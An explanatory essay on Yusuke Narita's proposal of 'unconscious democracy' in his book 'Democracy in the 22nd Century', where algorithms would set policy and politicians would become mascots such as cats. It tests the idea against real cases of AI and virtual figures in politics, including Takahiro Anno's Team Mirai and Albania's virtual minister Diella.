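# Yusuke Narita's claim that politicians could become mascots, cats or virtual characters

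## The book and what it says about cats

In *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (2022), the Japanese economist Yusuke Narita argues that a government could use data about people to work out what they want, and leave algorithms to choose the policies. Politicians would then have very little to decide. The book's subtitle translates as "Elections become algorithms, politicians become cats".

Narita calls the system *unconscious democracy* (無意識民主主義), or unconscious data democracy. It would infer what people want from data about them and use algorithms to turn that into policy, without relying on elections. Citizens' participation is "unconscious" because they would supply the data by going about their lives, and could influence policy without voting or thinking about politics.

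### Narita and his book

The proposal is close to Narita's professional work. He studied at the University of Tokyo, earned a doctorate in economics at MIT and founded a company, Hanjuku-kaso. The World Economic Forum's *Yusuke Narita*, a short biography, describes his research as the use of algorithms, data and evidence to improve social decisions, especially in education and health. Academyhills' *成田悠輔(なりた・ゆうすけ)*, a speaker's profile, lists the internet firm CyberAgent, the online clothing retailer ZOZO and the cities of New York and Chicago among his company's partners.

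He was an assistant professor at Yale when the book appeared and was still in that post in March 2024, according to *NARITA Yusuke*, his staff page at RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute where he was a visiting fellow until that month. Later biographies disagree. The World Economic Forum still lists Yale, while *Yusuke Narita*, an April 2025 interview in the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun, gives no university post and introduces him as an economist, data scientist, entrepreneur and "third-rate entertainer". The last label is a joke, but he does appear on comedy and variety programmes as well as in news and debate, and he is one of the best-known academics in Japan.

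SB Creative published the book, the first Narita had written alone, in July 2022. In *成田悠輔 著 『22世紀の民主主義』* (2023), a review for a journal of Iwate Prefectural University, the policy scholar Kazuya Sugitani says the book set bestseller records in many places, but he gives no sales figure. The paper band around the cover carried the message that nothing would change just because young people voted. The publisher repeats the point in its description and adds, "This is not cynicism." It reasons that voting is a move within the rules of the game, and that the rules themselves, including elections, need remaking.

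The book opens with a summary, followed by four chapters. In the first, "Breakdowns", Narita argues that democracies have done badly this century, both in economic growth and in the pandemic. Sugitani points out that Narita blames the internet and social media for this, whereas critics of democracy often blame foolish voters. In his account, they scattered opinions so widely that elections, an old technique, could no longer cope.

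The second chapter, "Struggle", considers repairing democracy through better incentives for politicians, media regulation, electoral reforms to narrow the gap between generations, and electronic voting. Narita grants that some of these have merit but thinks none addresses the underlying problem. The third chapter, "Escape", considers leaving. Tax havens already let money escape governments, and a "democracy haven" might do the same for people. Narita has some sympathy for such experiments but rejects them because leaving a broken system does not fix it. The fourth chapter, "The Conception", sets out unconscious democracy at length, and Sugitani explains the cat in the subtitle at this point in his review.

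### What the cat stands for

Sugitani paraphrases the passage as follows. New data make it possible to measure people's preferences in quantity, and evidence then identifies the policies that would satisfy them. The process has no place for elections or deliberation. A politician's ability stops mattering because anyone could do the job in such a society, so it would be no problem if the politician were a mascot-like character. The suggestion that a cat could be a politician follows from this reasoning.

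Narita's point about cats follows from his argument about algorithms. He needs an example of an office-holder with no political ability, and a cat is a vivid one. *Mascot politician* is a convenient term for any office-holder who represents a government to the public but does not choose its policies.

Sugitani's paraphrase is also much weaker than the subtitle. "Politicians become cats" is a forecast, while Sugitani reports something closer to a permission, that a mascot in office would do no harm if algorithms chose policy. A reader could accept this and still doubt the forecast, thinking that the algorithms will never be good enough or that voters would go on preferring people. A reader could also accept that ability would no longer matter and still object to a cat in office, because politicians do more than choose policy, such as answering for it afterwards.

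Virtual characters can fill the same role. Sugitani mentions none, but his phrase "mascot-like character" is broad enough to include a VTuber, an online performer who appears as an animated character, usually with a person supplying the voice and movements. A VTuber is a less clear example of Narita's idea than a cat, because the person behind the animation may have opinions about policy and may be very able. If a cat held office, somebody or something else would clearly be making the decisions.

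Sources differ on whether elections survive in Narita's proposal. Sugitani summarizes the fourth chapter as "democracy without elections", and one of its headings uses almost the same words. But Kyosuke Mido, in *22世紀の民主主義*, a prize-winning student review from Ryukoku University, describes a system that gathers the public's wishes from countless sources, including the internet and surveillance cameras, and keeps elections as one of them. In the reading notes *Democracy in the 22nd Century*, nishio (2023) likewise describes elections as one of several channels for public opinion, no longer the only one. These descriptions are compatible with Sugitani's if "without elections" means without depending on them. On that reading, people might still vote in Narita's 22nd century, but their ballots would be an input to the algorithm and would not by themselves put anyone in charge.

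Narita's underlying complaint is that a vote carries too little information. A ballot records a choice of candidate or party, but very little about what the voter wants done on any particular question. He has since made the same complaint about money. In *22世紀の資本主義* (2025), or "Capitalism in the 22nd Century", he imagines an economy in which data have replaced money, and he told Gakusei Shinbun that a 10,000-yen note earned by charity looks exactly like one earned by fraud. In both books he proposes replacing a crude signal, votes in one and money in the other, with a detailed record of behaviour.

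### The case that democracy is failing

All this would be idle if elections worked well enough. The research behind Narita's view that they do not is a statistical comparison of countries by Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*. Ayumi Sudo was then a student at Yale. They took 164 countries, scored each with a widely used index of electoral democracy (it combines free expression and association, clean elections and the extent of the suffrage), and asked how the score related to economic growth from 2001 to 2019 and to economic losses and COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The basic equation is simple:

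Growth = α + β × Democracy + γ × Controls + error

The coefficient β is the change in a country's annual growth associated with a rise of one standard deviation in its democracy score. Mexico and Denmark differ by roughly one standard deviation, and the United States and China by about three. β was −1.7 percentage points a year without controls and −1.2 with controls for climate, population density, age and diabetes.

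This correlation does not show that democracy slows growth. Established democracies tend to be rich, for instance, and rich countries tend to grow slowly whatever their politics. Narita and Sudo therefore used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that influenced how democratic a country became but does not affect its growth today in any other way. The researcher predicts each country's democracy score from that factor alone, then checks whether countries with higher predicted scores grew more slowly.

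They borrowed five such factors from earlier economists. The best known is the death rate of European colonists. According to the theory, Europeans did not settle where disease killed them in large numbers, and the colonial powers ruled those places through institutions designed to extract wealth. Europeans did settle in healthier climates, where they built institutions that protected individual liberties. The effects of both kinds of institutions persist today. The estimates below, without controls, show the effect of one standard deviation more democracy.

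| Instrument | Annual growth, 2001–2019 (points) | Growth in 2020 (points) | COVID-19 deaths per million, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate of European colonists | −2.2 | −1.7 | +350 |
| Population density in the 1500s | −2.3 | −1.5 | +349 |
| British legal origin | −1.8 | −1.7 | +298 |
| Share speaking English or another major Western European language | −1.2 | −1.8 | +438 |
| Crops and minerals | −2.4 | −2.2 | +279 |

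Narita and Sudo put the typical effect on growth at about 2 percentage points a year, which is very large given that average growth across the sample was 3.9 per cent. Taken literally, their estimate would attribute about six points of the annual growth gap between China and the United States to their political systems. The pattern holds without those two countries, without the whole G7, and with three other democracy indices. The same analysis for 1981–2000 found no harm from democracy, so Narita and Sudo treat the "curse" as new. When they examine how it works, they find less investment and trade in democracies, but no clear effect on productivity or the size of the labour force.

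Narita and Sudo concede that none of the five instruments is ideal, but they argue that the flaws differ. Disease, for example, may hold back growth directly, whereas dense settlement may help it, so the two errors would push the estimates in opposite directions. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because all five instruments in some way reflect how European colonisers and European influence shaped a country. If countries with less of that influence began to catch up after 2000 for reasons unrelated to how they choose their governments, the catching-up could appear as a penalty on democracy in the estimates from several instruments at once. The result survives controls for starting income and for continent, though it is less precise with the continent controls. The check on earlier decades shows that any bias is not a permanent feature of the method, but it cannot show what changed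 around the turn of the century.

Two of the results are also less certain than the table suggests. The growth estimate from the language instrument is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.9, so it can't be distinguished from zero by the usual standard. The pandemic figures use government-reported deaths. Narita and Sudo also tried excess deaths, which depend less on honest reporting, but data existed for fewer countries and the estimates were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

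Earlier research mostly suggested the opposite. Daron Acemoglu and others had found, largely with 20th-century data, that democracy helps growth. Narita and Sudo believed their study was the only one to find substantial harm from democracy to any important national outcome. A single result covering twenty years is a good reason to study democracy's recent record more closely, but it is weak evidence for replacing elections.

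Even if every estimate is right, it would not follow that a cat could do a politician's job. The study compares political systems and does not measure the ability of individual politicians. If the choice of system changes a country's growth by two percentage points a year, then it matters a great deal who governs and under what pressures, and the natural lesson would be to find better politicians or give the existing ones more room. Narita and Sudo draw roughly that lesson. They say that their analysis makes no general case against democracy, which has virtues apart from its results and may do better over a longer period, and they hope for governments able to take unpopular but effective action. Such governments need somebody capable in charge unless a machine can make the choices, and the growth figures have no bearing on whether it can.

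### From two remedies to three

Narita was less guarded in the newspapers. In *The Future of Democracy*, an essay for the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* (the Nikkei) of 20 August 2021, he held democracy responsible for the human and economic toll of 2020 and described a "political tax" on half the world, in lives and lost income. The English version also attributes slower productivity growth to democracies, whereas the following month's version of the paper reports slower growth in the value of output and no clear effect on productivity. Narita argued that viruses, online businesses and information on the internet all spread explosively, faster than an ordinary person can follow, so a government that must wait for public opinion will act too late.

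The essay considered only two ways out, struggle and flight. For struggle, Narita suggested paying politicians by results, guaranteeing re-election to those who hit a target such as GDP growth, and setting fixed terms or a retirement age so that they would worry less about the next vote. He then gave up on these reforms because the people who would have to pass them are those who win under the present rules. For flight, he described new states that would compete for citizens as companies compete for customers. He cited the Seasteading Institute, a project associated with the investor Peter Thiel that hopes to found autonomous communities on the high seas. The essay ends with the rich having moved to such places and everyone else still living under the electoral system.

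The earlier text doesn't mention cats, and a cat could hardly have fitted its argument. A bonus tied to GDP makes sense only for someone whose decisions affect GDP, so the programme of struggle assumes that politicians make decisions and could make better ones. The book, published eleven months later, keeps struggle and flight as its second and third chapters and adds the algorithmic remedy as its fourth. In the added chapter, Narita moves from trying to make politicians choose well to proposing that they no longer make the choices.

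## Why algorithms would leave politicians only a mascot's role

Narita first divides a politician's job in two. Politicians decide what a government does, and they also represent it in public, where people recognise, like and blame them. If algorithms could make all the decisions, the only job left would be representing the government. That takes no skill at policy, so a cat or a virtual character might be able to do it. Most of the argument is therefore about whether a machine could make those decisions from start to finish.

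### Many channels in place of one

A *channel* is a source of data about what people want, such as an election, a survey or recorded behaviour. Elections currently have a special standing because they decide who governs, but in Narita's scheme they would be one channel among many.

Narita argues against relying on elections partly because they are slow. According to notes on the wiki site Scrapbox, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has similarly described a vote as a few bits of information sent every two or four years.

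Frequent opinion polls would solve the problem of speed, but Narita wants many channels because each one is biased. Elections over-represent people who vote, and surveys over-represent respectable answers. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya gives the example of fast-food customers who keep asking for healthy products in questionnaires but don't buy them. Ohya is discussing "Database Politics", a closely related proposal to base policy on records of what people do. Those records are also biased, because people can choose only among things that already exist and that they can afford.

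Combining the channels should dilute these biases. The analogy in nishio's notes on the book is ensemble learning, in which several imperfect models make a prediction together and their mistakes partly cancel. If people's true weight on health were 0.6, and a survey overstated it by 0.2 while behavioural data understated it by 0.2, the average would be exactly right. But the average of several channels equals the truth plus their average error, so channels that err in the same direction don't correct one another. If nine channels depend on smartphones, adding a tenth that also does won't help include people who don't own a smartphone.

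Engineers who build an ensemble can also check it against known outcomes and give more weight to the models that predicted well, but nobody has a record of what the public truly wanted to check surveys or surveillance cameras against. The channels may also measure different things, since a person can sincerely value health and still buy a burger. The researcher Wataru Toyokawa opens *なぜミツバチは「集合愚」に陥らないのか？* (2026), an essay on honeybees and collective choice, with the trial scene from *Alice in Wonderland*. The jurors write down three conflicting dates, add them up and convert the total into shillings and pence. Averaging the channels need not be that absurd, but somebody has to show that their numbers are on the same scale.

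Direct voting on every question would also give a government much more information than elections do. Narita rejects it because it would demand too much of people's attention. They would have to study each question before voting, and a single city budget could take weeks of evenings. In nishio's summary, conscious electoral democracy places these "decision costs" on people, and an algorithm could take them over.

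*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a different way to save attention. Each citizen would have an AI agent as a political delegate, which would make direct democracy practical again. Narita would instead pool everyone's data. Either system could leave elected politicians with little to decide, so the mascot conclusion does not depend on Narita's design. Unlike voting, Narita's system includes people automatically. Mido points out that this makes participation half-compulsory, which is a problem if citizens have a right to stay out of politics.

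### Finding the aims and choosing the policy

A government needs a way to derive its aims from data about people. Narita proposes *evidence-based goal discovery*, which means working out from data which aims people hold and how much weight they give each. The next step is *evidence-based policymaking*, which means choosing the policy that data show to be most effective for a given aim. Goal discovery is the more radical step and the one that removes the politician. Governments already attempt evidence-based policymaking, though Keizai Seminar (2024), a Japanese economics magazine, noted that many obstacles still kept it from becoming established in Japan.

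Sugitani traces the idea to a 2019 essay in which Narita opposed evidence-based policy. Narita argued that unstable political wishes still determined how governments used evidence, so evidence-based policy merely served the powerful. A minister who wants a motorway, for example, can commission excellent research on where to build it without asking whether people want one. Narita called his remedy evidence-based goal formation in 2019, but the book calls it goal discovery and "evidence-based value judgement". Since no politician takes part at any stage, he expects the resulting policy to be free of political bias.

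Narita has a real technique for choosing policies. His research abstract on algorithms as natural experiments explains how to predict the performance of a new decision rule from the records of an old one, without running a new trial. Some algorithms choose partly at random, which amounts to running a small experiment. Others apply a cut-off, such as an income limit for a benefit. Families just above and just below the limit are nearly alike, so researchers can attribute later differences in their health or earnings to the benefit.

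Where the old rule chose partly at random, a standard way to make the prediction is to reweight its records:

Predicted result of the new rule = average of [recorded result × (chance that the new rule makes that choice ÷ chance that the old rule made it)]

If the old rule showed customers a certain coat one time in four, and the new rule would always show it, each record of a customer who saw the coat counts four times. Narita and his colleagues applied their methods to ZOZOTOWN, ZOZO's fashion site, and raised the click rate on recommendations in part of the site by about 40 per cent.

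The fashion site already had an aim, which was to get more clicks. Narita's ambitions go much further. *Toward a Data-Driven Society* (2022), Columbia Business School's summary of one of his talks, covers business applications, "micro" policy problems such as designing and evaluating education and healthcare policies, and "macro" problems such as data-driven democracy. His method of predicting results could work for all of these wherever suitable records exist, but a whole society has no equivalent of the click rate, so goal discovery is needed to find an aim.

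### An illustration with a mayor and a cat

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Narita's book. A city has two goals, health and jobs. A survey gives health a weight of 0.8 and jobs 0.2, while behavioural data give health 0.4 and jobs 0.6. Policy A would add 2 points to health and 5 to jobs, and Policy B would add 4 to health and 1 to jobs. The algorithm combines the two sets of weights into one, multiplies each policy's effects by the combined weights and adds up the results.

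| How the channels count | Weight on health | Weight on jobs | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Survey counts three times as much | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

When the survey and behaviour count equally, A wins, because (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) = 3.2. The policies tie when the survey counts twice as much as behaviour, and B wins when it counts three times as much. Only the weights change between the two rows, while residents' opinions and the known facts about each policy stay the same.

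Replacing the mayor with a cat changes neither result, because the calculation doesn't use the mayor's opinions or ability. Narita can say in this sense that ability stops mattering. Changing how the channels are combined does change the result, so whoever decides how to combine them has the influence that the mayor has lost.

The example also assumes that each policy has the same effects whoever is mayor. But an energetic mayor might get more jobs out of policy A by persuading employers to move to the city, which a cat could not do. Narita's proposal would need the civil service, or more software, to do the persuading and negotiating as well.

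### What would remain of the office

Constitutional monarchies already largely separate representing the country from making its decisions. A king or queen opens hospitals and appears on coins, while ministers run the government. Narita's proposal would divide the ministers' own jobs in the same way, with an algorithm doing the governing.

Letting algorithms make the decisions would also remove one of the usual reasons for holding elections. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made competition a central virtue of democracy in 1942. According to nishio's notes on the book, he valued elections because they create competition, which leads to the selection of better candidates. If the winner makes no decisions, voters have no reason to select for competence and might as well choose whoever they enjoy looking at, including a cat.

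### What the argument takes for granted

Politicians' ability stops mattering only if the algorithm covers every decision. Sugitani's account of the book contains no exception for emergencies, and Narita could hardly welcome one, since the pandemic was among his main examples of democracies performing badly. Yet his method of predicting results is weakest in emergencies, because the reweighting formula works only for choices that the old rule sometimes made. If no government in the records ever closed its schools, the formula divides by zero, and somebody has to use judgement instead. A city could still safely keep a cat as mayor if it appointed an emergency chief with real powers. But the chief would hold political power and would need to be good at using it, so the broader claim that politicians in general could be mascots would fail.

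Even in quieter times, an algorithm that compares policies needs somebody or something to propose them. In the illustration, a policy that added 4 to both health and jobs would beat A and B under either way of combining the channels, but only if someone thought of it. Ohya goes further, arguing that people choose among existing things and do not yet want what has never existed, so records of their choices are a poor guide to what they would come to value. Ohya therefore compares politicians to entrepreneurs, who guess what people will want. When European countries abolished the death penalty, many of their citizens opposed abolition, but Ohya says that those citizens now find it natural. A system that followed their preferences at the time might have kept the death penalty. This is a good argument for leaving room for political imagination, but a weaker one for trusting politicians in general,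 since they can also guess wrong, and Ohya admits that many entrepreneurs fail. Narita could reply that software might one day propose policies and forecast changes in taste, but he would then be relying on much more than data on what people want now.

A mascot must also have no power to overrule the algorithm, or at least no need to use it. In the book's summary, Narita gives people the job of rejecting an algorithm's bad choices. Doing this well takes judgement. A cat could still be mayor if citizens or a court held this veto, but if the mayor held it, the choice of mayor would matter a great deal, because a cat would never object to anything. And as long as the law requires the mayor's signature, someone will have to sign for the cat, and that person will gain a veto that nobody voted to give them.

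It is also unclear who would set and correct the algorithm. Sugitani lists the role of experts in unconscious democracy among the points that still need discussion. In *On Democracy in the 21.5th Century*, nishio notes a sharper criticism from the writer Touki Yuki, who goes by Tonfi. Tonfi worries that technocrats would dominate, that someone must select the data and the algorithms, and that citizens would lose the initiative. The illustration supports the worry about selection, since a technician who raised the survey's share would have changed the city's policy without asking anyone.

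Narita's view of democracy makes this problem look smaller than it is. He titles one part of his fourth chapter "Democracy is the Transformation of Data". If that is all democracy is, a more accurate transformation is a better democracy, and running it is a job for specialists. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on AI in politics, Eubanks (2025) calls the similar idea that democracy is an information system a "thorny premise". One reason to agree is that people often accept decisions they dislike because they had an equal say in who would make them, and measuring their wishes more accurately does not give them that say.

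This objection does not strictly refute the claim that a cat could be mayor. If an unaccountable committee controls the algorithm, the mayor's ability still makes no difference, even if the arrangement is a bad one. But the claim then loses most of its appeal, because the committee makes the political choices and needs the ability to make them well. If an elected parliament supervises the algorithm instead, its members have to understand what they are supervising, so they would be ordinary politicians whom cats could not replace.

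Of the duties left to politicians, taking blame is the one a cat would do worst. Narita's mascot is meant to absorb the public's anger as well as its affection. People can be angry with a cat, but it cannot explain a decision, and removing it from office would not change the algorithm. Anger at an elected mayor has some effect because the mayor wants to keep the job and can change the policy. A VTuber could read out an explanation, but someone who understood the decision would have to write it.

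So a cat could do the job if representing a government means only performing ceremonies and giving people a target for their anger. If it also includes answering for decisions, the office needs a person who understands them and can get them changed, or a separate body has to do that work alongside the cat. The worst arrangement would be a cat with no such body, because people would direct their anger at the animal and overlook the algorithm's designers.

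## Virtual and AI figures in real politics

Nobody has tried Narita's scheme of unconscious democracy. The closest real examples are the virtual characters and AI programs that politicians have put before the public in elections, in a party and in one national cabinet. In none of these cases did an algorithm set a government's policy while the office-holder had no power. Each case still raises the questions of who makes the decisions, who appears in public, and whom people can remove if the decisions are bad.

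The earliest cases were novelty candidates. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and another named Sam ran for office in New Zealand, according to philosopher Ted Lechterman's article *Could AI replace politicians?* (Interaksyon, 2026). Later cases are more informative because they involve substantial votes or an official title.

### An avatar that listens

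Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without party backing or money for advertising. His AI avatar, trained on his manifesto, answered about 8,600 questions from voters during a seventeen-day continuous livestream. Schneier and Sanders report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) that he won more than 150,000 votes and came fifth of 56 candidates.

The avatar could explain the manifesto but could not change it. Anno changed it himself with the help of *broad listening*, which means using software, now often language models, to collect and summarise the views of many people. He posted the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to one another's code, and invited the public to edit it. In July 2024 one user suggested publicly funding an RSV vaccine for pregnant women, to protect against a respiratory virus, and the change was in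 the manifesto a day later. Anno accepted 87 changes in that campaign, some of them technical corrections.

His team then built a chatbot, Idobata, that turns an ordinary conversation into a proposed edit. The first manifesto of his new party, Team Mirai ("Future Party"), attracted about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot, which works out to about 2 per cent of the chatbot's suggestions and roughly 80 per cent of the few that people filed directly. The direct contributors may have been more expert or closer to the party, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of the public's ideas. But somebody still had to reject more than 9,000 suggestions after the software had collected them, and Schneier and Sanders state that Anno decides which proposals to accept.

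Anno said he doesn't use the tools to count votes because the people who use them may not represent the population and the AI may distort what they say. He uses the tools to find views he would otherwise miss. Narita's many channels have the same weaknesses, which he would address by adding more, whereas Anno relies on a politician's judgement.

Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025, when Team Mirai received more than 1.5 million votes nationally. In the lower-house election of February 2026, the party won nearly four million votes and eleven seats, its first in that chamber, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy*. Before the vote, its app had collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions.

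When the major parties were promising to cut the sales tax, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions from the public and decided to keep the rate. It instead offered families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Software that followed popular demand might well have recommended the cut. Anno's party took an ordinary political risk, since voters could have punished it for the decision.

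Anno does share one of Narita's hopes, that a political system should depend less on gifted individuals. After visiting Taiwan, he reported that use of Join, the government's online consultation platform, had fallen, and that it had lost its "star" steward when Audrey Tang left office. He concluded that Team Mirai's tools must be able to run without a charismatic leader. So far this applies only to collecting opinions, and even there his own ability has mattered a good deal, since he is still the lead engineer on some of the tools.

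### Promises to let AI decide

Michihito Matsuda, a former professional wrestler who campaigns in a mask as the "AI mayor", goes much further by promising to replace all politicians with AI. Citizens would register their views on every issue online, and an AI would form policy from them. Anyone could inspect the algorithms and revise them if they proved biased or wrong. *Could Japan soon be governed by chatbots?* (Patrick, 2025) explains that Matsuda runs as a "representative of AI" because a machine cannot legally stand for office.

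Matsuda's plan would leave humans very little to do in office. For one campaign he calculated that 80 per cent of a mayor's duties could be done by robots or dropped, and that AI could generate the creative remainder. People would still state their views and check the algorithms, and a human would hold the title of mayor for as long as the law requires one. Matsuda would then be much like Narita's cat, except that he would keep every legal power to ignore the AI, even if he had promised to obey it.

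Matsuda's plan also differs from Narita's in asking citizens to give their opinions on every question. This demands the attention that Narita wanted to spare them, but they would at least know what they had told the system. Open algorithms would also partly answer the objection that technicians would hold the real power, provided that enough citizens read and understood the code.

Matsuda has never come close to winning. He has stood in three mayoral elections and one for governor, taking 8 per cent in his first attempt and nearly 3,000 votes when he ran for governor of Tokyo. Anno, who used AI to listen to voters, came fifth of 56 candidates in the same Tokyo race, with more than fifty times as many votes as Matsuda, who wanted AI to rule. The result is only weak evidence of what voters want from AI, because the two men differed in many other ways and Matsuda, a masked former wrestler, would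 probably have struggled on any platform.

In September 2025 a small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth (再生の道), announced an AI leader that looked even more like one of Narita's mascots. Lau and Asada's *AI have a dream?* describes it as a chatbot penguin. All 42 of the party's candidates had lost in the Tokyo assembly election in June and all ten in the upper-house election in July, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student at Kyoto University, won the contest to succeed him and then declared that the AI would be the new leader.

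Reports differ on how much power the penguin would have. Tokyo Weekender quotes Okumura as saying, "We'll develop AI and have it make decisions for the party," and Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin* reports that it would make all the key decisions. The Jamaica Observer (2025) describes a smaller role, in which the AI would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among members but would not dictate their political activities. Okumura had not yet decided when and how it would start.

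Okumura's plan reverses Narita's arrangement, because the penguin would be both the decision-maker and the face. The law requires a human representative, so Okumura would remain the nominal leader and act as the AI's assistant, which makes the human the mascot politician. Even if the plan worked perfectly, the penguin would be running only a party, not a city, and that party had just lost every seat it contested.

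### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has given a virtual character a place in its government, at least in name. Diella, an animated woman in traditional dress, began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. By September it had logged 972,000 interactions, according to the Albanian Government. That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

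The title came with no legal powers of its own. The president's decree appointing the new ministers left out Diella because an earlier decree had already made Rama responsible for establishing and running the virtual ministry (Euronews Albania, *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*). The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) adds that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025) reports that the avatar's speech to parliament responded to this point by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood".

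In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Its role in judging tenders was slow to arrive. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* noted in August 2026 that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee them. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports that on 7 October the minister Delina Ibrahimaj said public procurement would start using AI that autumn. In November Diella acted as a presenter, introducing a new system of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

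Diella has done plenty of that kind of work. In August 2026, Rama publicly asked it what it thought of the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, and it replied that she was a colleague with valuable experience in public service. Dervishi (2026), in *Ironia e Lutfi Dervishit*, remarks drily that the answer suited a member of the cabinet.

Diella has also drawn anger, as Narita expects a mascot to. When Rama gave Diella the floor in September 2025, opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so the opposition debated an avatar when it should have been debating the government's programme. The Lowy Institute cites a harsher description of Diella as "avatar democracy", a simulation in which accountability becomes performance.

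The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and oversees it. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director, whom they suspect of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and the investigation was still going on. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) pointed out the irony of the scandal on the avatar's first anniversary. The case matters for Narita's argument because an incorruptible avatar gives no protection against corruption among the people who run the software.

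Diella's face is that of the actor Anila Bisha, who says she licensed her face and voice for one year, for the e-Albania assistant only, and learned of the ministerial role from the live broadcast of Rama's announcement. She is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company for €1 million. The government rejects her claim. Bisha told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar might say in parliament.

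### Who can be removed

Two Japanese mayors use AI in their work while still running their cities. Katsuaki Uechi of Yokosuka has an AI avatar that gives speeches in fluent English on the city's website, and Kentaro Motomura of Sagamihara has begun using AI drafts to answer his city council, according to Patrick.

| Case | Who decides | Public face | Who can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anno and Team Mirai | Anno and his colleagues | Anno, helped by an avatar | Anno and his colleagues, by voters |
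| Matsuda's plan | An AI, from citizens' stated views | Matsuda in a mask | Matsuda, by voters |
| Path to Rebirth's plan | An AI, on some internal matters | A penguin | Okumura, by the party |
| Diella | Rama, his ministers and officials | An animated woman | Rama and his ministers, by parliament or voters |
| Yokosuka and Sagamihara | The mayors | The mayors, with an avatar or AI drafts | The mayors, by voters |

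In the cases that went beyond a plan, the people who make the decisions can be removed, and removing them can change policy. Under the two plans, voters could dismiss Matsuda or party members could dismiss Okumura, but the decisions would stay the same unless the successor also changed the software.

AI has also entered politics in the opposite way to the one Narita imagined. In Tokyo, Tirana, Yokosuka and Sagamihara, software has taken over some public appearances and explanations, while people still make the decisions. This may simply be because a chatbot that answers questions is cheap and needs no change in the law, so the pattern could still change. But it does mean that the success of a virtual figure is poor evidence that software will later govern.

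The evidence that the public would accept such a face is encouraging for Narita but thin. Anno's results suggest that an avatar need not put voters off, though nobody knows how many votes it won him, and Diella has never stood for election. People express more enthusiasm in surveys than Matsuda's results would suggest. In a 2021 poll by IE University, Lechterman's institution, a majority of Europeans said they would like AI to replace at least some of their politicians, but people may be more willing to say this in a poll than to vote for it.

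None of these cases tests whether a government works when nobody in office makes the decisions. To find out, a city would have to bind itself to an algorithm's choices, give the mayor no power to overrule them, and continue the arrangement until it faced a crisis.

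## What the provocation is for, and how Japanese readers responded

Readers could take Narita's subtitle about cats as a joke to win attention, a forecast or a proposal. They would judge a joke only by whether it gets people to open the book, a forecast by whether it comes true, and a proposal by whether it is a good idea to begin with.

### A joke, a forecast or a proposal

The cat is at least partly a joke, since another animal, such as a goldfish, would have made Narita's point equally well. But Sugitani, while finding the book's tone light and often provocative, judged its references solid and its data reliable, and concluded that it was not a passing whim.

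Narita's publisher denies that the book is cynical and calls remaking the rules of politics "nothing less than a revolution". People have to carry out a revolution, so the word suits a proposal better than a forecast. But the publisher was trying to sell the book, and in its description it calls for new rules without mentioning cats.

The subtitle is nearly impossible to check as a forecast, because the 22nd century begins in 2101, 79 years after the book came out, when most of its readers will be dead. Narita gives up on electoral reform because the politicians who win under the present rules would have to pass it. That is also a reason to doubt his forecast, because those politicians would have even less reason to vote for a system that turned them into mascots. The distant date allows time for attitudes to change but doesn't explain why they would.

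The most sensible reading is that Narita is proposing unconscious democracy. Setting it in the distant future lets him describe it without saying who would pass the law, and the cat makes one of its consequences memorable. Sugitani seems to read the book in much the same way. He calls it a bold "prediction of the future" but also says that whether people adopt the scheme depends on their own choices.

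Narita made a harsher provocation in 2021, when he suggested on a news programme that the only solution to the burdens of Japan's ageing society was the mass suicide of old people. The remark later spread widely online, according to The College Fix's *Yale professor* (2023). He told the New York Times in February 2023 that his words were "taken out of context" and that he had been discussing how to move older people out of leadership posts in business and politics, as the American anti-abortion group Live Action (2023) reported. By his account, then, he had used shocking words for a fairly ordinary proposal. The cat instead makes a drastic proposal seem charming, and a reader who laughs at it may overlook how much power voters would give up.

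### An earlier plan to read the public's mind

According to Sugitani, Narita admits that his idea is not especially new. Sugitani says anyone familiar with philosophy will think first of *General Will 2.0*, a 2011 book by the critic and philosopher Hiroki Azuma. The "general will" was Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 18th-century term for what a people wants as a whole. Azuma thought the huge amount of material on Twitter, Facebook and other sites could reveal this will, much as Google predicts a search from earlier searches.

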